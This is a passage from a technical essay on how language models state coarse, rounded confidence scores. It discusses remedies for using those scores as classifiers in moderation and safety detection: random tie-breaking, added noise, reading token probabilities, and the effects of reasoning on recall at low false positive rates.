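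A suggested explanation for the coarse scores is that models learn to round from people, who like round numbers and wrote most of the training text. Research by Mellers and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), found that typical forecasters tend to give multiples of 10%, whereas the best ones work in single percentage points. Models also round numbers that don't express confidence. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), between 89% and 100% of the percentages that models recommended for parts of an investment portfolio were multiples of five.

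Dai and Wang tested how strongly models favor multiples of five by asking them to state confidence on unusual ranges. A model that followed the given range and spread its answers evenly across it would give multiples of five about 20% of the time.

| Range | Multiples of five, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 89% to 97% |
| 0 to 97 | 85% to 94% |
| 0 to 73 | 71% to 83% |
| 3 to 38 | 58% to 68% |

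The unusual ranges weaken the habit but do not remove it. On the range from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the answers fell clearly outside the permitted limits. The models seem to choose familiar numbers more than they use the scale they were given.

But a general preference for common numbers can't be the whole cause. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that six open models favour small digits in arithmetic, which are also more common in training text, while confidences mostly begin with 9. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that when asked to pick any number between 1 and 100, models with instruction tuning (training to follow requests) almost never picked a multiple of ten, while models without it didn't avoid them. Which numbers models favour therefore depends on the kind of statement. Models may have learned that people say "95% sure", much as they learned that people think of 37 as more random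 than 40. This human origin remains a plausible guess, because none of these experiments traces confidence scores to particular training text.

The habit also depends on how much the prompt leaves open. Beyazit and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B three prompts. The first asked it to choose relevant features and a formula, then state a probability. The second also required precise numerical values for the features, and the third added explicit weights. The number of distinct scores rose from 28 to 89 to 179. In the investment advice, web search similarly cut the share of multiples of five from 89–97% to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family. So models can write finer numbers when they have something to calculate with. The added digits may not carry information, though, as Qwen's ranking quality fell with each more detailed prompt (a later section compares such prompts).

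### Whether the rounding hides a finer signal

Beyazit and colleagues go further and propose that the model has a precise internal estimate, which it rounds when it writes the score. Internal values of 0.93 and 0.96 would then both come out as 0.95. If they are right, the order within a tied group still exists inside the model, and an operator with more access could recover it.

Their evidence is that the precision-recall and ROC curves from written probabilities look similar to the curve from Qwen's token probabilities. I find this weak because a curve summarises all cases together, so two scores can produce the same curve but rank individual cases differently. The two scores also came from different prompts. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held answers and written confidences fixed in five open models and changed only the context in which they read the token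 probability. This changed the gap in calibration error between the two kinds of score by 0.287 on average, compared with a gap of 0.304.

In Cacioli's trials, token probability hardly predicted the confidence that models wrote. This is evidence against the idea that models round their token probabilities, though over 90% of the written confidences were at the top of the scale, which left little variation to predict. The remaining variation was informative, since models gave lower confidence on average to questions that more of them got wrong.

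Stronger evidence for an internal signal comes from experiments on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They took the activations at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had no comparable effect. The model therefore forms an estimate right after answering, before it has to state a number. This estimate also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

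*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small set of internal components that push the written number up largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. In that case, the model is overwriting a fine estimate with a default more than rounding it. The two mechanisms can coexist, and both produce large tied groups. Rounding would leave traces of the original estimate in the probabilities of the written digits for an operator to use, but a strong default could erase most of them. Neither paper measures how much of the order within a tied group survives.

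Further training does not easily break the concentration, and Wang and colleagues show why. Suppose a model writes confidence value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and training rewards it for calibrated confidence. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for writing $c_i$ and $J$ the average reward over all values. Each step of training changes the model's preference for $c_i$ (its logit, the number from which the model computes $\pi_i$) in proportion to

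$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $\eta_i$ is that logit. The reward here lies between $-1$ and 0, so a value that the model writes once in a thousand answers gets a push of at most 0.001, however well it would fit. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, calibration error fell but the separation of right from wrong answers did not improve, because the model mostly moved probability between a few favoured values. First fine-tuning the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale did broaden its range. An operator who can only send text to a black-box classifier has to hope that the provider does this.

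### What a different scale changes

The operator can at least choose the confidence scale. Dai and Wang compared five scales using *meta-d′*, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines it as the sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings, where sensitivity is the distance between two bell curves in standard deviations. Zero means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and higher values mean better separation.

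| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.22 |

For all six models, including the two Llama 4 models, the 0–20 scale beat 0–100, and 0–5 was the worst. Accuracy on the questions stayed about the same. But the gains are small. If we take the bell curves literally, moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raises the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one by one to two percentage points.

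The design may also favour some scales. Dai and Wang divide confidences into high and low at a fixed cut-off, either 0.9 or 0.95 of the scale. Above 0.9, the 0–10 scale has one value, the 0–20 scale has two and the 0–100 scale has ten. Part of the difference between scales could therefore come from where the cut-off falls among the numbers a model gives most often. Dai and Wang also divide meta-d′ by sensitivity on the task to allow for difficulty, and this ratio can be unstable. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), storing a model's weights at a different precision changed the order of four subject areas ranked by this ratio, but not their order when ranked by a direct measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

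Better separation at one cut-off does not necessarily bring more thresholds. A 0–20 scale allows 21 values, about as many as the models already used on 0–100. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried a scale from 0 to 9, which left the area under their accuracy curve almost unchanged (0.716 against 0.713 for Qwen3-32B with steps). But the five most common values covered 99% of the cases, up from 92%.

Removing the unused bottom of the scale does not spread the confidence scores out either. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's scores spanned about 12 points on the 0–100 scale, but only about 3 when Dai and Wang asked for a number from 60 to 100. Meta-d′ also fell, from 1.84 to 1.38.

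Changing the scale or wording also means choosing the threshold again on labelled cases. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of asking for confidence, in models including ones with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On a 0–100 scale, 13,121 of 15,000 answers came with a confidence of 90 or higher. The 0–100 scores had a correlation of −0.07 with the confidence from one of the other prompts.

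## The case for breaking ties at random

An operator who can't get finer scores can still split a tied group at random. If the target falls between what two adjacent thresholds achieve, the system flags every case above the tied group, a random share of the cases in it, and none below it. This requires no more model calls or access to the model's internals. Once the operator knows the right share, it also requires no new labels, just a random number for each tied case.

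In the six-score example, flagging the 100 cases at 0.98 and a random 80 of the 300 cases at 0.95 raised recall from 19.6% to 32.4% at 90% precision. Random selection also reduces the reviews needed for an average recall of 95% from 2,500 to 1,850, made up of the top 1,000 cases and a random 850 of the 1,500 at 0.30.

### Calculating the share

Suppose that $n_0$ cases score above the tied group, of which $a_0$ are positive, and that the group itself has $n$ cases, of which $a$ are positive. If the system flags each tied case with probability $\lambda$, it flags $n_0+\lambda n$ cases on average, including $a_0+\lambda a$ positives. Setting these averages equal to a review capacity $K$, a recall target $r$ (with $P$ positives in total) or a precision target $p$ gives

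$$\lambda_{\text{capacity}}=\frac{K-n_0}{n},\qquad \lambda_{\text{recall}}=\frac{rP-a_0}{a},\qquad \lambda_{\text{precision}}=\frac{a_0-p\,n_0}{p\,n-a}.$$

The 100 cases at 0.98 contain 98 positives, eight more than a precision of 90% requires. Each case in the group at 0.95 is positive with probability 0.8, so including one reduces this surplus by 0.1 on average. The surplus is therefore enough to include 80 of the group's 300 cases, which gives $\lambda=80/300\approx 0.267$.

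| Target | Flagged for certain | Tied group | Share flagged | Result on average | Best threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of 90% | 100 | 300 at 0.95 | 26.7% | 32.4% recall | 19.6% recall |
| Recall of 95% | 1,000 | 1,500 at 0.30 | 56.7% | 1,850 reviews | 2,500 reviews |
| At most 500 reviews | 400 | 200 at 0.90 | 50% | 75.6% recall | 67.6% recall |
| False positive rate of 1% | 400 | 200 at 0.90 | 27.5% | 72.0% recall | 67.6% recall |

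The capacity formula needs no labels. The other formulas depend on a labelled sample, and errors in that sample carry over to the result. For example, if only 75% of the cases at 0.95 were positive, the same share would give a precision of about 88%.

Random selection also can't raise precision above that of the purest group, because a random part of a group has, on average, the same share of positives as the whole group. The purest group in the example has a precision of 98%, so random selection can't meet a target of 99%.

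### Why no other rule on the same scores does better

Statisticians solved this problem for hypothesis tests, where it arises when the data can take only a few values. A test decides whether to reject a hypothesis, such as "this post is harmless". Its *level* is the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, and its *power* is the probability of rejecting a false one. If flagging a post counts as rejection, the level is the false positive rate and the power is recall.

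Lehmann and Romano, in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, compare the choice of a test to shopping on a limited budget. The buyer ranks items by value per dollar and takes them in that order. Here the items are scores, the value of a score is its frequency among positives, and its price is its frequency among negatives. At some point the next item costs more than the money left. A *randomized test* gets around this by buying a fraction of the item, which means rejecting with a certain probability when that score comes up. If the false positive rate is $f_a$ without the tied group and $f_b$ with it, a limit of $f$ between the two gives

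$$\lambda=\frac{f-f_a}{f_b-f_a}.$$

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no rule that uses only the scores, random or not, has higher recall than random tie-breaking at the same false positive rate. The proof assumes that the system takes the groups of tied items in descending order of their ratio of true positives to false positives, which in the example means from the highest score down.

Scott, Niranjan and Prager (1998), in *Realisable Classifiers*, reached the same formula from ROC curves. For each case, they choose at random which of two existing classifiers to use. On average, the mixture's false positive rate and recall fall on the straight line between the two classifiers' ROC points, at a position set by $\lambda$. Two thresholds on the same score give different results only for cases that score between them, so mixing neighbouring thresholds means flagging a random share of one tied group.

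The researchers tested this on thyroid records with two simple linear classifiers. They found the outer boundary of the two ROC curves on 1,700 records, then applied the mixtures to 1,700 others. The results followed the predicted boundary.

This boundary, the *convex hull*, also helps when scores are out of order. In an earlier variation of the example, 200 of the 400 cases at 0.70 were positive, a higher share than the 80 of 200 at 0.90. Mixing the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.70 skips the one at 0.90 and gives every case in both groups the same chance of selection, so about 47% of the added cases are positive instead of 40%. Provost and Fawcett prove in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that a weighted coin can reach any point on the hull. They also show that a point on the hull gives the best selection the available classifiers allow for a workforce that can handle $K$ cases.

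### Targets that hold on average

These results are all averages over the random draw. If the system draws exactly 80 of the 300 cases at 0.95, the number of positives among them has a standard deviation of about three, which corresponds to 1.7 percentage points of precision. Precision falls below 90% in about 43% of draws, and the chance of missing the 95% recall target is about the same.

An operator can add a margin by reviewing 1,050 of the cases at 0.30 instead of 850. This raises the chance of reaching 95% recall from about 57% to 96%, and the total of 2,050 reviews is still well below 2,500. The calculation assumes the composition of each group is known. A later section covers guarantees that allow for uncertainty about it.

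Precision varies less at larger volumes. With a hundred times as many cases in the same proportions, its standard deviation would be under 0.2 points. This is a good reason to accept randomness in a classifier even if one rejects it in a scientific test. A researcher usually runs a test once, so a good average over imaginary repetitions is of little use, but a moderation system makes thousands of such decisions, so its operator gets results close to the average.

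If the cases come in a batch, the system can also hit a coverage or capacity target exactly by shuffling the tied cases and taking as many as it needs. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) compares a learned filter for model answers with a baseline at equal coverage, but the filter's scores had so many ties that coverage in one setting was 0.873 instead of 0.593. With this mismatch, every confidence interval for the filter's benefit included zero. Breaking the ties at random, averaged over 100 draws, matched coverage to three decimals and reversed that result. However, the tie rule was not part of the original plan, and some settings covered too few answers to interpret.

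An evaluation can report the exact average over all possible random tie-breaks without drawing one, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does when a review budget runs out inside a tied group.

### Adding noise to the scores

Beyazit and colleagues break ties by adding random numbers to the scores, so the operator can keep using an ordinary threshold. Their unsupervised method takes the gap between each case's score and the next higher score the model has given to any case, then adds a random number drawn uniformly between zero and just under that gap. In the example, scores of 0.95 spread out between 0.95 and 0.98, and scores of 0.90 between 0.90 and 0.95. Cases that had the same score end up in random order, but they all stay below cases that had a higher score.

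A threshold between 0.95 and 0.98 now flags a random share of the cases scored 0.95. To flag 26.7% of them, the operator sets the threshold at $0.98-0.267\times 0.03=0.972$. The method gives the same results as mixing two thresholds, and it needs labels only to choose where the threshold goes.

The noisy scores no longer estimate probability, though. In the example, noise spreads the scores of 0.30 up to 0.70, so half of these 1,500 cases land above 0.5. An accept-or-defer rule that takes its label from the noisy score would label those 750 cases positive, although only 2% of them are. An operator using this rule should keep the model's label and add noise only to the confidence in it. Adding noise gains nothing with a cost target, since making the same decision for every case in a group is already optimal.

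The published code also leaves all cases with a score of exactly 1.0 tied. It counts 0 and 1 among the possible scores, so a score of 0.98 can move up towards 1, but there is no higher value than 1.0, so the code adds no noise to those cases. These ties are at the end of the scale where operators with high precision targets work.

Suppose the model had given the top 400 cases in the example a score of 1.0. The strictest threshold would flag all of them, with a precision of 84.5%. Adding noise to their scores would let an operator meet a tighter limit on reviews or false positives, but it could not raise precision to 90%, because no group with higher precision scores above this one. This problem probably did little harm in the experiments of Beyazit and colleagues, since their recall values rule out a large group at the top score. It would matter much more for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro,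 which gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100 in Dai and Wang's tests.

### A trained version

The unsupervised method keeps the model's order even where it is wrong. The supervised version uses labelled cases to correct it. A small neural network $f$, with two hidden layers of eight units, receives the model's written probabilities for both classes but not the case itself. The new score is

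$$\hat{s}=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(f(s)+\sigma z\big),$$

where $z$ is a random draw from a standard bell curve and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Training adjusts $f$ and $\sigma$ together to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to $1/\sigma$. Lower error favours less noise and the penalty favours more. Without noise, the network would be an ordinary recalibration. Unlike the uniform noise, this noise has no fixed limit, so cases from neighbouring groups can change places.

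A two-call variant queries the model for its probabilities a second time at a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes the output more random, and gives both answers to the network. The network trains on 20 answers per case but needs only two in use.

The researchers tested all versions with Claude 3.0 Sonnet on their 11 datasets combined, using about 21,000 cases for training and as many for testing. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and the figure after each PR-AUC value is two standard deviations.

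| Method | Model calls | Distinct values | Granularity of precision | Granularity of recall | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written probability | 1 | 15 | 0.078 | 0.451 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
| Uniform noise | 1 | 18,673 | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.72 ± 0.01 |
| Trained network with noise | 1 | 20,596 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Trained network, two calls | 2 | 20,607 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.79 ± 0.05 |

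The noise removes nearly all of the gap in recall. The small drop in area with uniform noise may not be a real loss, because straight lines between distant points tend to inflate the area for scores with few values, as Beyazit and colleagues note. On individual datasets, uniform noise also improved the average granularity of recall from 0.426 to 0.058 and left the area about the same (0.76 against 0.75).

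The gains in area from the trained versions have other causes. When the researchers trained the network without noise, performance still improved, but the number of distinct values did not increase. Labels therefore account for the improvement with one call, which is within the margin of error. Most of the improvement with two calls presumably comes from the information in the second answer. The averages also exclude runs in which training failed, which happened on some very small datasets. An operator with few labels could have the same problem.

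Adding noise easily produces fine granularity. Beyazit and colleagues point out that replacing every score with a uniform random number would give the finest granularity of all, but no ability to classify. A later section discusses whether the added operating points lead to better decisions.

Noise can also be added during training. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to state better confidences, with and without small random changes to the target values. On trivia questions, the model trained with noise used 81 distinct confidence values and the one trained without it used 12. Across all the datasets, the two models separated right from wrong answers about equally well (area under the ROC curve of 0.76 and 0.77). Training with noise gives finer scores without a random draw for each case, but only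 operators who can fine-tune the model can use it.

### The same score, a different outcome

The main objection to breaking ties at random is that chance decides what happens to a particular person. If two users write posts with the same score, or even the same words, the system might remove only one of them.

The same objection has kept randomized tests out of statistical practice. Lehmann and Romano say in a footnote that practitioners usually choose a significance level they can reach exactly, much as an operator might settle for 98% precision and 19.6% recall. Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, writes that every statistician with a doctorate learns the theory but never uses it on real data, because two analysts with identical data can reach opposite decisions.

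Geyer gives the example of testing whether a success rate is below 30%, using 20 trials. Rejecting at two or fewer successes gives a level of 3.5%, and rejecting at three or fewer gives 10.7%. To get a level of exactly 5%, the test must always reject at two or fewer and reject about 20% of the time at three. (Geyer's notes print a probability of 0.52 at two successes, which comes from an off-by-one error in the code and gives a level of only 2.2%.) Geyer prefers to report the probability of rejection without making the random draw. A moderation system can't do this, because it has to either send each post to a reviewer or not.

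Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) point out in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* that random classifiers are also hard to test and debug, and that people can exploit them by trying again. In the example, a violating post with a score of 0.95 goes unflagged 73% of the time. A user who posts it twice gets at least one copy through 93% of the time.

Making the draw repeatable solves much of this. The code for the uniform noise uses a fresh random number on every run, but an operator can instead compute one from the case identifier with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a random-looking number that is always the same for that text. The system flags a tied case if its number, scaled to between 0 and 1, is below $\lambda$. Running the system again gives the same decisions, and an auditor can check each one. Cotter and colleagues prove that hashing comes close to the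 error rates of the random classifier as long as no single input makes up too much of the data.

When a user resubmits a post, it normally gets a new identifier and therefore a new draw. Hashing the post's text instead prevents this, but then all copies share one draw. If 100 of the 300 posts at 0.95 were copies of the same spam message, the system would flag either about 53 posts or about 153, instead of the intended 80. A user could also still get a new draw by changing a single space. Cotter and colleagues suggest grouping similar inputs before hashing, which protects better against small changes but makes the overall error rates less accurate.

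Random tie-breaking still treats posts with equal scores differently. Cotter and colleagues observe that people often accept a lottery as fair if they trust the procedure. This defence is more convincing when the lottery allocates reviews than when it decides which posts to delete. In the recall example, it only determines which 850 of 1,500 low-scoring posts a person looks at. When reviewers have limited capacity, the alternative may be to review posts in order of arrival, which is no less arbitrary.

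Randomness also lets the operator see what the system misses, which a fixed threshold does not. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explains how the payments company Stripe used randomness to evaluate its fraud detection. Stripe cannot learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, so it lets through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block. In the slides' example, the model would block 100,000 of a million charges, and the system lets 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 charges, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 charges, so the model catches about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 fraudulent charges scored too low to block, so recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%.

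The same weighting works for a tied group. If reviewers find 17 violations in a random 56.7% of the cases scored 0.30, the whole group contains about $17/0.567=30$, and about 13 of them are still online. A single day's estimate is rough, with a standard deviation of about five, but combining estimates from more days makes it more precise.

Breaking ties at random gives information only about cases that had some chance of review. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) states that, in general, judging a classifier on cases where it abstained requires abstention to be random and never certain. In the example, the 7,500 cases at 0.05 have no chance of review, so the draw gives no information about the 12 positives among them. To estimate those, the operator would also have to send reviewers a small random sample of the lowest group.

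## The case for reading the model's token probabilities

If the interface returns token probabilities, the operator can use them to rank cases with the same written score instead of breaking ties at random, which treats those cases as interchangeable. Supporters of this approach argue that the model does distinguish between tied cases, but that the difference is lost when it writes a round number.

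Direct evidence comes from language models that grade texts on a numerical scale. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o grade each response in a pair separately, from 1 to 9. The written grades tied in 17% of the pairs. In those pairs, the average grade weighted by the model's token probabilities picked the better response 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Llama-3.1-8B tied in 35% of the pairs, and its token probabilities picked the better response in 69% of those. A finer scale was not a substitute for the probabilities, since on a scale from 1 to 99 GPT-4o still tied in 20% of the pairs and Llama-3.1-8B in 24%.

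A yes-or-no verdict discards even more information. In *Auditing the Judge*, three open models answered mathematics problems and then judged their own answers with a yes or a no. The written verdicts gave areas under the ROC curve between 0.52 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, while the probability of "yes" at the same position gave 0.70 to 0.87. When reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, a classifier trained on the models' internal activations found more errors than the token probabilities did, so token probabilities also omit some of what the model has computed.

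### Three ways to build a score

The simplest score is the one Pinterest's system uses, the share of "yes" in the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Since several tokens can spell the same answer, with or without a capital letter or a leading space, *Auditing the Judge* adds them up first:

$$s=\frac{\sum_{v\in V_{\text{yes}}}P(v)}{\sum_{v\in V_{\text{yes}}}P(v)+\sum_{v\in V_{\text{no}}}P(v)}.$$

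$V_{\text{yes}}$ and $V_{\text{no}}$ are the sets of tokens that count as "yes" and "no". A careless rule can put the wrong tokens in these sets. For example, a search for words starting with "no" matches 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including "not" and "November". The choice of rule changed the area under the ROC curve by only about 0.001, presumably because such words are very unlikely where the model has to give a verdict. Using only the 20 most likely tokens, which is all that commercial interfaces typically return, changed the area by less than 0.0001.

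A judge that grades on a scale gives a probability to each possible grade. The operator can take the expected value instead of the grade the model writes:

$$\bar{s}=\sum_{k}k\,\frac{P(k)}{\sum_{j}P(j)},$$

where $k$ and $j$ run over the permitted grades. The division is necessary because some of the probability goes to tokens that are not grades. Suppose a judge gives one text a 60% chance of a 4, 35% of a 5 and 5% of a 3, and another text 60% of a 4, 10% of a 5 and 30% of a 3. It most likely writes 4 for both, but the expected grades are 4.3 and 3.8.

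Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that such pairs exist, so written grades can lose differences that the expected value keeps. The expected value has blind spots of its own, since a certain 4 and an even split between 3 and 5 both average 4. (The formula printed in *TrustJudge* applies an exponential to quantities that the text calls probabilities. It gives the right weights only if those inputs are logprobs.)

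The third method applies the same idea to a written confidence such as 95. Merdjanovska and colleagues call it *verbalization logprobs*. For models that write each digit as a separate token, they compute

$$\hat{c}=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(x_i=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(x_{i+1}=d),$$

where $x_i$ is the tens digit and $x_{i+1}$ the units digit. Here is how two posts that both receive a written confidence of 95 might come apart:

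| | Tens digit | Units digit, after a 9 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 9 (70%), 8 (25%), 7 (5%) | 5 (60%), 8 (25%), 0 (10%), 2 (5%) | 86.5 + 5.1 = 91.6 |
| Post B | 9 (98%), 8 (2%) | 5 (50%), 8 (40%), 9 (10%) | 89.8 + 6.6 = 96.4 |

The formula treats the two digits as independent, although the probabilities for the second depend on the first. For post A, the model wrote a 9 first, so the interface returns only the units probabilities that follow a 9. Computing the exact expected value would also require those that follow an 8 and a 7, which would take extra runs of the model. If the average units digit were 4.5 after an 8 and 5 after a 7, the exact score would be 91.4 instead of 91.6. Average units digits can differ by at most 9, so the error is at most $9(1-p)$ points, where $p$ is the probability of the tens digit that the model wrote. The approximation is therefore best when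 $p$ is close to 1.

The printed formula covers only 0 to 99, so the operator needs an extra rule if the model often writes 100. If the model's vocabulary has single tokens for whole numbers such as 95, the operator should use the expected value over those tokens, which also avoids the independence problem.

### What the digit probabilities add

With Qwen3-32B, verbalization logprobs raised the number of distinct confidence values from between 8 and 12 per dataset to between 630 and 2,227. The share of cases with one of the five most common values fell from 92% to 1%. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve, drawn with steps, rose from 0.713 to 0.736. Both methods need a single call and cost 1.7 times as much as asking for the label alone. Averaging the written confidence over four answers gave 0.734 at 6.8 times the cost of the label. (A later section looks at how many more cases the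 finer score lets a system automate.)

Using the digit probabilities made the scores clearly finer but improved the ranking only slightly. The area under the ROC curve for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.661 to 0.670, while asking the model for its two best guesses did better, at 0.689. As a rough calculation, suppose that a third of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer had the same written confidence, and that the digit probabilities changed the order of only those pairs. They would then have put about 53% of the tied pairs in the right order, hardly better than chance. Part of the 2.3-point gain in the area under the accuracy-rejection curve may also come simply from splitting groups of tied answers, since splitting them at random would raise a stepped curve too.

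The judges' token probabilities did much better on tied grades, at around 70%. Beyond what they write, models may hold more detail about a text's quality than about their own chance of being right. This would fit the evidence from an earlier section that part of a stated confidence is a default mostly unrelated to the answer. The tasks and models differ too much to be sure of this explanation.

Kim and Kang read the probabilities of the same answers in different prompts, and their results raise the more basic objection that there may be no single signal inside the model to read. When the answer followed a bare question, the token score separated right from wrong answers with an average ROC area of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for the written confidence. When the answer followed the prompt that had produced it, the token score's average area was 0.757. The area rose in all 20 combinations of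 model and dataset.

An operator can largely meet this objection by reading the probability where the model gives its answer. The threshold is harder to carry over between prompts, since the average token score rose from 0.149 with one prompt to 0.732 with the other. However, these were probabilities of free-form answers, which can vary in wording more than a forced yes or no.

### Scores crowded near 0 and 1

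Token probabilities also cluster. Sun and colleagues computed the yes-or-no score for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini, the two of their nine models for which they had logprobs. These scores ranked cases slightly better than the written confidence did, raising PR-AUC by 0.003 to 0.050. But between 65% and 94% of cases had a confidence above 0.99, and rounding to four decimals left only 24 to 91 acceptance levels.

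Scores can be crowded together and still differ. In *Auditing the Judge*, between 68% and 96% of the scores lay within 0.02 of either end of the scale, yet each combination of model and dataset had between 137 and 1,686 distinct values. Limited numerical precision produced some exact ties, the largest with 173 of 4,883 cases. But at the cut-off for reviewing 5% of the answers, at most two answers were tied, so an operator could select almost exactly 5% if the system stored the scores unrounded.

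Sun and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a constant $T$. For the yes-or-no score with a single token for each answer, the log-odds are simply the difference between the two logprobs:

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}},\qquad s_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})/T}}.$$

Two cases with confidences of 0.999 and 0.9999 have log-odds of 6.9 and 9.2. Temperature scaling with $T=4$ changes the confidences to 0.849 and 0.909. Their order stays the same, so thresholds can select the same sets of cases as before. An operator who can set a threshold of 0.9995 can separate the two cases without scaling.

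The experiment did not allow such thresholds. It used 200 fixed values from 0 to 1, about 0.005 apart, the highest two being 0.995 and 1. Both cases score between those two, so none of the 200 values separates them. Scaling moves their scores to 0.849 and 0.909, which have a dozen of the values between them. This is why scaling appeared to help so much. For GPT-4o-mini, the largest coverage with a risk of at most 5% rose from 0–5% to 63–75%, depending on the dataset. With exact thresholds, the system could have had at least that coverage without scaling.

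The remedy is mostly engineering. A system that stores unrounded log-odds and sets its threshold on them can control precision and recall without temperature scaling. If a dashboard allows thresholds with only two decimals, scaling spreads the scores over the available settings.

### Control at a 1% false positive rate

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) makes the most demanding comparison of written and token scores. It tests safety detection, where the model decides whether a user's prompt or an AI's response is unsafe, and hallucination detection, where the model decides whether an answer goes beyond or contradicts the documents it should rely on. A false alarm blocks a legitimate request or makes the system regenerate a correct answer, so the paper measures recall at a false positive rate of at most 1%.

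They ran every model with and without reasoning before the verdict. To get the token score, they added the beginning of the expected output to the prompt, up to the point where the label had to follow, and read the probabilities of the two labels. In the runs with reasoning, they let the model finish that first. To turn off reasoning in models that reason by default, they inserted an empty reasoning section.

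For one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, they also asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and compared both scores under the same prompt. The table gives the average recall over nine safety datasets at a false positive rate of at most 1%.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Written confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the token score found three times as many unsafe texts as the written confidence. But the two scores ranked the texts similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it (though as low as 0.68 on one dataset).

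A correlation over all texts is weak evidence about the few that matter here, the harmless texts with the highest scores. Under a 1% limit, the system can flag only ten of 1,000 harmless texts. If the model gives its highest confidence to 30 of them, even the strictest threshold breaks the limit, and recall is zero however well the score ranks the rest. This probably happened often, because written confidence without reasoning had a recall of exactly zero on five of the nine datasets. On one of them, XSTest, the token score found 94.9% of the unsafe texts.

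The zeros make the written scores look less useful than they are. If the highest-confidence group contained 3% of the harmless texts and 60% of the unsafe ones, flagging a random third of it would meet the limit with a recall of 20%. Chegini and colleagues tested only fixed thresholds, so their table doesn't show how much of the gap random tie-breaking would close.

### Reasoning makes errors look certain

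The table also shows the main objection to token probabilities. Reasoning before the verdict cut the token score's recall almost in half, and recall fell more steeply, from 31.7% to 8.1%, when the prompt asked for a label without a confidence. Chegini and colleagues report 19 averages for combinations of model and task, and reasoning lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate in all of them. Yet it raised accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 in 16 of the 19.

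The contrast was sharpest in a version of Llama-3-8B that the researchers had fine-tuned for safety detection. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but lowered its recall from 40.0% to 13.8% at a 1% false positive rate and from 19.8% to 3.7% at a 0.1% rate. If 1% of posts break the rules, even a recall of 40% at a 1% false positive rate means a precision of only 29%.

Accuracy and recall can diverge like this because they depend on different parts of the scale. Accuracy depends on how many harmless texts score above 0.5, whereas recall under a strict limit depends on how many score near 1. In a safety experiment, Llama-3-8B without reasoning wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and added 63 new ones, leaving 453. But it also pushed most scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. The remaining errors then scored as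 high as the true violations, so no threshold could remove them without losing the violations as well.

Chegini and colleagues tracked this process by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading the label probabilities at that point. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned towards the wrong answer. The average probability across all false positives also rose steadily, to nearly 100%. Part of this rise is a selection effect, since a false positive has to end above 50%, but that alone would not bring the average close to 100%.

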